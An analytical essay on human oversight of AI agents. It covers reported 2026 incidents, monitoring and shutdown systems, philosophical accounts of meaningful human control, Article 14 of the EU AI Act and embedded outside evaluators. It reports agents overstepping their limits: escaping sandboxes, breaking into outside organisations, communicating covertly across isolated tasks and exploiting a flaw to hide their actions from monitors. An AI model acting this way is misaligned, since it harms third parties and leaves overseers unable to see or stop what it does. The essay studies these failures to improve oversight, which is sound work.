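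The pause that followed ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by then OpenAI had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems as well as its containment. The shutdown improvements suggest that the company also saw the two and a half hours as a problem. OpenAI says that by November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

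Better shutdown systems still depend on a monitor that sees the activity. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that red-team agents found ways for agents to communicate across isolated tasks, among other weaknesses. A new unauthorised message board is therefore a realistic possibility, although OpenAI has since made repairs. METR and Redwood Research found a more direct threat to monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An agent that used such a flaw would not have triggered an alert, so the 30-minute rule would never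 have taken effect.

### How long outsiders wait to hear

A laboratory's delay also affects the organisations its agents break into, because they can't change stolen passwords or look for other damage until they know about the intrusion. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, but other organisations may have less capable security teams. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI began a broad review after the July incident and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

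Some of these warnings came late. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used several exposed Hugging Face accounts on 26 May and created a repository there without permission. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July break-in. It published the details on 26 August, three months later and five weeks after it had announced the July break-in. The September incident became public much faster. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training by 25 September, five days after the model got out. Only hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer.

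Anthropic had a similar delay. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. If the earliest breach happened in April, the public heard of it 91 to 120 days later. That period includes the time Anthropic took to notice, investigate and report the breach, so it can't be compared directly with the 55 days before OpenAI made its connection.

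Misconfigured evaluations are especially hard to catch with a monitor. A model that attacks a target during a hacking test is doing what the operator asked. If the operator wrongly believes the target is simulated, the transcript may look entirely normal, and a monitor set up on the same assumption has no basis for raising an alert. The monitor would need independent information about where the traffic is going, such as a network record showing a connection to a real company.

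The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs during a cyber evaluation, agents with internet access went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming, it promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they run, and review how it designs them. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

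OpenAI's response to the alert of 5 July addressed only part of the problem. It tightened access to the package service, which was running again within hours, and restarted the evaluations within two days. But its chain-of-thought monitors still did not cover those evaluations, and the test still contained the impossible tasks that had led agents to look for a way out.

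## Is control still human when software makes the decision?

OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down a run by itself when an alert is severe enough, and Claude Code's auto mode already refuses commands without asking anyone. People disagree about whether arrangements like these strengthen human control or hand it to software.

One side judges control by results. Operators don't want an agent to delete a customer database, so if a monitor prevents this more often than they would, it gives them more of what they want. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so it seems odd to say that only the testers' decisions were under human control. Drivers accept something similar from anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply faster than a foot could.

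The other side points out that the driver still decides to brake. On this view, people control a system only if they understand what it is doing, make the decisions that matter and answer for the outcome. If an update makes the classifier allow a kind of command it used to block, the operator may never find out. Overall results could even improve without anyone having decided that the new exception is acceptable.

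The results view works best when everyone agrees on what the operator wanted, for example that a stolen password was not part of the plan. When a request is ambiguous, someone has to settle what the operator intended before anyone can judge whether the outcome matched it.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers came to this problem through weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed account of what that meant. Some scholars thought a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another argued that commanders keep enough control by planning the operation properly, even if nobody is involved when the weapon fires. There is much the same dispute over whether operators of AI systems should respond to approval prompts or rely on monitors set up in advance.

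*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that an autonomous system must meet to be under meaningful human control. It adapts them from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia fails the first requirement, because even a strong reason to act may not move them. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fails the second requirement, because those reasons came from somebody else.

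The first condition for a machine is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. This includes how it would have behaved if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no errors, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Good results are therefore not enough if the system gets them by responding to the wrong thing. Tracking doesn't require perfection, and how reliable a system must be depends on what people use it for.

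The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, even without any bad faith.

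This account doesn't require a person to approve each action, because people can exercise control from a distance and in advance. But a monitor with excellent results would still fail its standard unless someone understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Control doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty because of that control.

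### An operator, a monitor and an alert

An operator who approves commands by habit is nearly always correct, because nearly all the commands are harmless. But like the wolf classifier, the operator is correct for the wrong reason, and would probably approve a dangerous command too. Tracking fails unless something else in the system would catch that command.

Tracing is less clear. The operator launched the agent, could have opened the script and knows who will have to explain the result. Responsibility can also go back to an earlier choice, as it does for a driver who was too drunk to avoid a crash but had chosen to drink. An operator who saves the rule `Bash(python:*)` on Monday to avoid prompts is responsible for a deletion it allows on Thursday. If an employer instead assigned the operator seven terminals and fifty prompts an hour, responsibility goes back to whoever designed the job.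 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an earlier description of such work, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", as an example of presence without control.

A monitor configured by a team can track human reasons much better, but it matters whose reasons it tracks. Auto mode won't approve sending company code to an outside destination even when the user asks. This can still count as human control, though not the operator's, because the relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers. On the ambiguous tasks in the April test, the classifier did no better than chance, so it wasn't tracking anyone's reasons very well. Whether a monitor is under human control can therefore depend on the kind of decision it makes.

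The team can also repeat the mistake of the programmers and commanders. Its engineers may know the monitor's miss rate but assume that operators are still watching, while the operators may assume the monitor catches everything, even though they know they are responsible. Publishing miss rates, as Anthropic does, helps. A company could also name one person who receives the test results, can change or switch off the monitor, and is responsible for what it misses.

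Operators have a duty here too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, and that designers must make this check reasonably easy. For a coding agent, that would mean looking at the saved permission rules and the sandbox settings before a long session. The harness should show both in one place.

The last case is an alert that no one understands. Suppose a monitor pages an engineer about unusual traffic in a package service. The engineer can stop any run but can't tell what the alert means, and lets the work continue. If the engineer would have done the same whether or not the danger was real, the alert made no difference and the system didn't track anything. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew more than this engineer, but their advice also left the evaluation running.

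A rule that stops the run whenever nobody can explain the alert would do better, even if software carries it out. The run would stop if the danger were real, and the decision would trace to the people who wrote the rule, provided they understood its downsides and accepted responsibility for them. An automatic stop can therefore be under more human control than a decision by a person who doesn't understand the alert. This doesn't apply to restarting, because nobody can know whether the cause is gone until somebody understands what happened. It also doesn't apply to every stop, since halting an agent halfway through changing a live database could do more damage than letting it finish.

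A company can satisfy the tracing condition too easily, because after almost any accident it can find someone who was "in a position to understand" the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this weakness by requiring people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, which depends on training, time and authority as well as job titles. Even so, someone has to check before an accident that such people exist.

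### When a human overseer protects the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For the 2021 draft of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 40 such policies and found that they assume people can do the oversight asked of them, while the evidence suggests they can't. His second objection, kept in the 2022 published version, is that when the overseer can't correct the algorithm, the rule makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets both the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when it fails.

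Approval prompts could help sell an agent without making it much safer. A vendor can truthfully say that a person approves every risky command, and this may persuade customers who would have refused an unsupervised agent, even if the person approves nearly everything. Green doesn't think stronger wording solves the problem. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes his warning against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure for the harm algorithms do.

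He would put the main burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

Green's argument arguably counts only against untested oversight. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is the kind of evidence Green asks for, and a company could run a similar one on its own staff before relying on them. Institutional review also happens at intervals, whereas a coding agent may get a new model every few months and can delete a database in seconds, so someone still has to be able to stop it between reviews. Green's argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that a company shouldn't use its overseers' presence as a reason to deploy a system until it has measured how often they catch dangerous actions.

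In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the technology. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

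Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At extreme angles the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors, but not on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so only the pilots could have failed.

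An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might be charged. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An operator at a terminal could easily end up in the same position. The log would show that the operator approved `scripts/rebuild_data.sh` at 14:02, but probably not what the script did or how many prompts came before it. Because the harness had paused and displayed the command as designed, the operator's approval would look like the only mistake.

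There are good replies to Elish, and she makes some of them herself. Operators sometimes make mistakes, and she accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. Automation has also made flying much safer. Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person, either. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public learned of it only after months of inquiry had identified the software as the cause, and press reports blamed the computer. After the Hugging Face break-in, critics blamed OpenAI more than its on-call staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control.

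Outsiders investigated the July case, but a developer whose agent deletes a client's files will rarely have investigators on their side. The best protection is a record, kept with the approval, of what the screen showed and what the operator had time to check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

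1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

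The first and third duties fit the tracing condition well, because someone who doesn't understand the system can't meaningfully take responsibility for it. They would also rule out handing alerts to staff who can't interpret them. The second duty is the weakest, because people can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. A provider could meet this duty with a training slide, but a test with planted errors would give a regulator better evidence of whether operators resist the bias.

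The fourth and fifth duties can also be harder to meet than they sound. An operator can override a recommendation about a loan before anyone acts on it, but can't reverse an email that an agent has sent. Pressing a key to stop an agent doesn't bring the system to a safe halt if the agent's child processes keep running.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

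Even then, most of the work described in OpenAI's incident reports would fall outside Article 14. The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a model meant for sale wouldn't qualify. The other is more important for the laboratories because it covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, which includes training runs and pre-release evaluations. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and applying it to agents that escaped from a sandbox would be a stretch.

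The exemption doesn't clearly cover an evaluation of a model that is already on sale, and it may not cover a company that uses a system itself, since that can count as putting it into service. But these limits make little difference to Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that writes software or attempts hacking exercises isn't normally high-risk, but the same model would be if a company used it to rank job applicants. Article 14 would therefore require a trained overseer for the hiring tool but not for a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents.

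The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development, and report serious incidents. This gives regulators a way to ask about training and internal testing, but the Act doesn't specify who at a laboratory must watch a run or who can stop it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

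With little law covering their internal work, Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they would have access comparable to an employee's to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

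The case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies goes beyond transparency. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an outsider can't test by asking a model questions, such as which work the monitors cover and how staff respond to an alert.

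Anthropic has given at least one organisation much of what it promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

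Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic directly funds the work of Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

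It is too early to say how much difference METR's new access has made. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without working inside the company.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors and gave each a narrower task:

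| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
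| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under further terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

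This access is useful but more limited than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides too much of what assessors see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support this objection. Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI, who have a grievance but also know how the company works, say the arrangement makes it easy to hide things.

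The missing messages matter because the OpenAI leaders who restarted the evaluations in July didn't know what another team had already seen. An evaluator who could read both groups' messages might have made the connection, but someone limited to one training run and a list of approved contacts probably wouldn't have. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

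Neither programme seems to give outsiders control in the sense of deciding what happens. The reported terms cover what evaluators may see, whom they may ask and what they may publish, but mention no power to stop a run or block a release. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks. But those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds and try to persuade.

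That still helps with tracing. An evaluator can discover that nobody understands a monitor, or that two teams each think the other is responsible for it, while there is time to fix the problem. Scrutiny can also change the system itself, as OpenAI says it did after METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring. An evaluator's judgment would become a form of control only if the company bound itself in advance, for example by agreeing not to start a training run until the evaluator had accepted its safety case, or if a regulator imposed the same condition. The evaluator would then need enough access to judge the safety case well, and would share responsibility for a bad decision.
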